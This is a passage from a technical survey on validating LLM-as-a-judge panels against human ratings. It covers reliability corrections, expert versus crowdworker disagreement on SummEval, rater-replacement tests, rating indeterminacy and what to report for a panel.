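R(k) = k R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) R(1)).

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives the necessary figures for the short news summaries of SummEval. For coherence, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.559, so the average of three experts has

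R(3) = 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.79.

Even a perfect judge would have an expected correlation of only √0.79, or 0.89. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 0.57, or 0.57/0.89 = 0.64 after correction. By the same formulas, it would have reached about 0.48 against one expert and 0.61 against nine, so correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are not directly comparable.

Disagreement among human raters also complicates comparisons between dimensions. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges correlated better with people on dimensions where people agreed with each other, such as completeness. It concludes that the same dimensions are hard for both people and judges, but noisier human ratings on some dimensions would lower the correlation there even if the judges did equally well on every dimension.

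The ceiling set by the reliability of the average human rating can be much higher than the level a single person reaches. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes this ceiling from a second benchmark, the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters' spoken fluency ratings was so reliable that the ceiling was 0.99, but a single rater's correlation with that average was only 0.62.

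On SummEval, one expert's coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of the other two experts, clearly higher than the judge's 0.57 with the average of all three. For relevance, both correlations were 0.59. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because an average of three experts is more reliable than an average of two. The formulas predict that the judge's relevance correlation with an average of two experts would be about 0.56.

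The correction can mislead in several ways:

- It becomes unstable when reliability is low. An observed correlation of 0.5 corrects to 0.91 if the reliability is 0.3 and to an impossible 1.12 if it is 0.2.
- It treats raters' shared errors as truth. SummEval's experts rated twice, the second time with each other's scores in view, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. They may have fixed careless mistakes, but they may also have adopted each other's opinions.
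- It treats all disagreement as noise, even when two raters hold different but reasonable standards.
- It doesn't show whether the raters measured the quality the evaluator cares about.

### Experts and crowdworkers

SummEval contains a striking case of the last problem. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries with the same instructions, and Narayanan compared one judge's scores with each group's average:

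| Dimension | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks either fairly good or useless, depending on which group of human raters it is compared with. Both groups' average ratings were reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers on coherence), so correcting for noise does not change this difference.

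A better judge would not predict the crowdworkers' ratings any better. As Narayanan moved from a judge with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. A panel of judges is unlikely to help either, since the average of three human experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

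The crowdworkers' ratings varied consistently with the source article, but not with the system that wrote the summary. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings, against 6% expected by chance. The system explained about 1%, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The crowdworkers seem to have responded to features that all 16 summaries of an article shared. Narayanan rules out summary length and a general impression of quality as explanations, but does not find the cause.

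This does not prove that crowdworkers are poor raters, because the groups also followed different procedures. Only the experts had a second round. An evaluator can run the same check on any collection with reports by several systems. If the human ratings barely differ between systems, they are a poor standard for a panel meant to rank those systems. Comparing two groups of raters is much harder with existing data. Of 13 collections Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed it for single texts.

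The choice of raters also mattered in a separate study of SummEval by Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They estimated the quality of each summary once from human ratings and once from the ratings of 17 small open models, and the correlation between the two estimates was 0.37. It rose to 0.41 when they dropped the ten smallest models, and to 0.69 when they also dropped the crowdworkers.

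### More agreement among judges, but not with people

CheckEval raised agreement between judges far more than it raised their agreement with people. Han and Kim directly tested whether making judges agree brings them closer to human ratings. A model splits a rubric into separate clauses, and five judges apply each one to the development texts. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrites the clauses on which the judges disagree most, using the disputed texts and the judges' reasons but no human ratings.

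The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They applied six versions of each rubric: the original, a published judging prompt, a rewrite of the whole rubric, the original as a list of clauses, that list with the disputed clauses rewritten, and that list with an equal number of other clauses rewritten. The texts were summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and replies from Topical-Chat. The main results were:

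| Dataset and measure | Original | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, between judges (alpha) | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval, with experts (Kendall) | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, between judges (alpha) | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, with physicians (macro F1) | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Topical-Chat, between judges (alpha) | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
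| Topical-Chat, with annotators (Spearman) | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the judges (alpha) by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Kendall's correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), so a large improvement is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect on agreement between the judges, but it matched human judgements better than rewriting the disputed clauses did on all three datasets, though that difference could be chance.

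The other two datasets showed no clear effect on either kind of agreement. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items.

If judges disagree about whether one inconsistent term in a long report deserves a "no", the editor can end the disagreement by writing that it does. The judges will then agree with each other, but possibly not with the human raters, who may have tolerated a single slip. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human ratings or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

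### Replacing one human rater

When people disagree, an average or majority of their ratings may represent nobody's view. An evaluator can instead test whether a model fits into the group of raters as well as a person does. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) replaced one human rater's ratings at a time with a model's and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. They counted the model as able to replace the rater if alpha did not fall.

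One study used 631 German answers by students of economics and medicine, averaging about 1,000 characters. Two to five people had rated each answer on criteria that were mostly yes/no questions. The researchers tried 523 combinations of model and prompt, using 15 open models. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination could replace at least one person without lowering alpha.

This result is a best case. Across all the experiments, the researchers attempted about 20,000 replacements, nearly 200 per criterion, and only 15% left alpha as high as before. With that many attempts, a few would probably succeed by luck, and the researchers did not retest the successful ones on new answers. Their "ensemble" uses the best combination for each criterion instead of averaging the models' ratings, so the study doesn't test a panel.

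Alpha can also rise for the wrong reason. In one task, three people had an alpha of 0.04 on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, apparently because one of them used a different standard. Replacing one person with a model raised alpha to 0.47. The outlier may have been wrong, but alpha would also rise if the outlier had been the only one who was right. Replacing two people worked for 93 criteria, slightly more than replacing one, but with two models and one person, much of alpha reflects how well the models agree with each other.

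*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a more formal version that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts. The test sets each rater aside in turn and compares how closely that rater and the model match the remaining raters. It gives the model an allowance because a model is cheaper. Baumartz and colleagues set this allowance at 0.15, the recommended value for skilled raters. The model passes if it does well enough on a significance test against at least half of the raters. In the essay study, at least one combination passed for 90 of the 103 criteria, and 42% of all combinations tested passed.

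The original test requires the same people to rate every text, which is rarely practical with long reports. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and the same number of human ratings for each. It then replaces one of those ratings with the model's and checks whether agreement is nearly as high as among people alone. About 100 texts are often enough, and models passed in about half of the real settings tested. An evaluator can use a panel score in place of the model's rating in any of these tests. A pass means the panel agrees with the raters nearly as much as they agree with each other, which is easy to achieve if the raters barely agree.

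### When several answers are defensible

Sometimes a single rater would accept more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how requiring one answer can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose "yes" and "no" are both defensible for 30 of 100 reports, but people always say no when they must choose. Judge A also considers both answers defensible but says yes, so it agrees with people on only 70% of the reports, although it has made no mistakes. Judge B says no to the same 30 reports and gets 20 clear cases wrong, yet it agrees with people on 80%.

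Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges on 11 tasks, mostly with short texts. They asked each judge for a single answer and for every answer it considered reasonable, and found that judges resolved doubtful cases very differently. In one comparison on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the usual measure and Mistral Small seventh. When the measure allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's decisions matched people's 30% less well.

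The human judgements in this comparison are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only single answers from people, so the researchers assumed various rates at which people would also have accepted the other answer. The ranking depends on that rate, which an evaluator would have to measure.

The easiest remedy is to state in the question how to handle doubtful cases. For the report with one inconsistent section out of ten, the instruction could be "answer no if any section uses a key term in a different sense". Another option is to add a "maybe" answer, reserved for cases where yes and no are both reasonable. If people have already given single answers, the evaluator can ask them about a small sample again and let them mark every acceptable answer. In the experiments, 100 items re-rated this way were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data. If re-rating is impossible,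 comparing the distribution of the judges' answers with that of people's answers usually works better than comparing majority answers.

### Texts that stay hard for judges

A panel can match people's ratings on average and still struggle with different texts. Cong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, which separates quality from severity much as the regression of Dubois and colleagues does. For a rating on SummEval's five-point scale, the log-odds of a score of c + 1 rather than c are

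quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the dimension − threshold c.

The fitted model gives an expected rating for each summary, rater and dimension. Cong and colleagues calculated the average distance between the actual and expected ratings, which they call "residual hardness", separately for people and for their 17 judges. Across 6,400 combinations of a summary and a dimension, the rank correlation between the human and judge values was only 0.09. It was still 0.09 when they included only the experts and the seven larger judges, even though these two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.69.

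The mismatch depended on the dimension. The researchers called a case hard for a group if its residual was above that group's median. Of the consistency ratings, 75% were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Rating consistency requires checking a summary's facts against the article, which may be difficult for models with at most 14 billion parameters.

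However, part of this "hardness" may come from clear differences in a summary's quality between dimensions. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality level for all four dimensions, so if a summary is fluent but false, its consistency ratings will be far from the expected ones even if every rater agrees.

Simple features, such as how many numbers a summary contains, weakly predicted which cases were hard for judges but easy for people. Given a random pair of one such case and one other case, predictions from these features were right about which was which 63% of the time. That is not accurate enough to decide alone which texts people should check, but it could help in choosing texts for a validation sample.

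### What to report for a panel

An evaluator should compare the panel with a plain average of all the judges and with the single judge that did best on the development set, not the test set. The comparison with the plain average shows whether a more elaborate rule for combining ratings improves the results enough to justify its added complexity.

All the methods must also cover the same texts. In Han and Kim's results for SummEval, the majority vote has a Kendall correlation of 0.550 and the average has 0.501, but the majority vote's figure covers only the 974 of 1,280 ratings for which a majority existed. The omitted ratings were probably the harder cases, so the comparison probably favours the majority vote.

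Results for each dimension belong in the report too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. The best judge can also change with the dimension. On SummEval, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation with human ratings for consistency (0.75) and a larger Qwen3 model had the highest for coherence (0.58).

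Every comparison needs a margin of error that allows for related texts. SummEval's 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles. If the errors for summaries of the same article have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula for the effective number of judges, the 16 summaries of one article count as 6.4 independent ones, and the whole collection counts as 640. Narayanan and Han and Kim both account for this by resampling whole articles together with their summaries, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does the same with whole papers. To compare a panel with its best judge, the evaluator calculates the difference between them in every resample, so that an unusually easy sample helps both equally.

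This accounts for the choice of texts but not the choice of raters. With only three raters, resampling them gives little information, so it is clearer to report the panel's agreement with each person separately, as *SLR-Eval* does for its two reviewers, and to repeat the analysis leaving out one rater at a time. For long reports, an evaluator can first try a panel on LongJudgeBench, which already has human references, and save the budget for new ratings of the kind of reports the panel will score.
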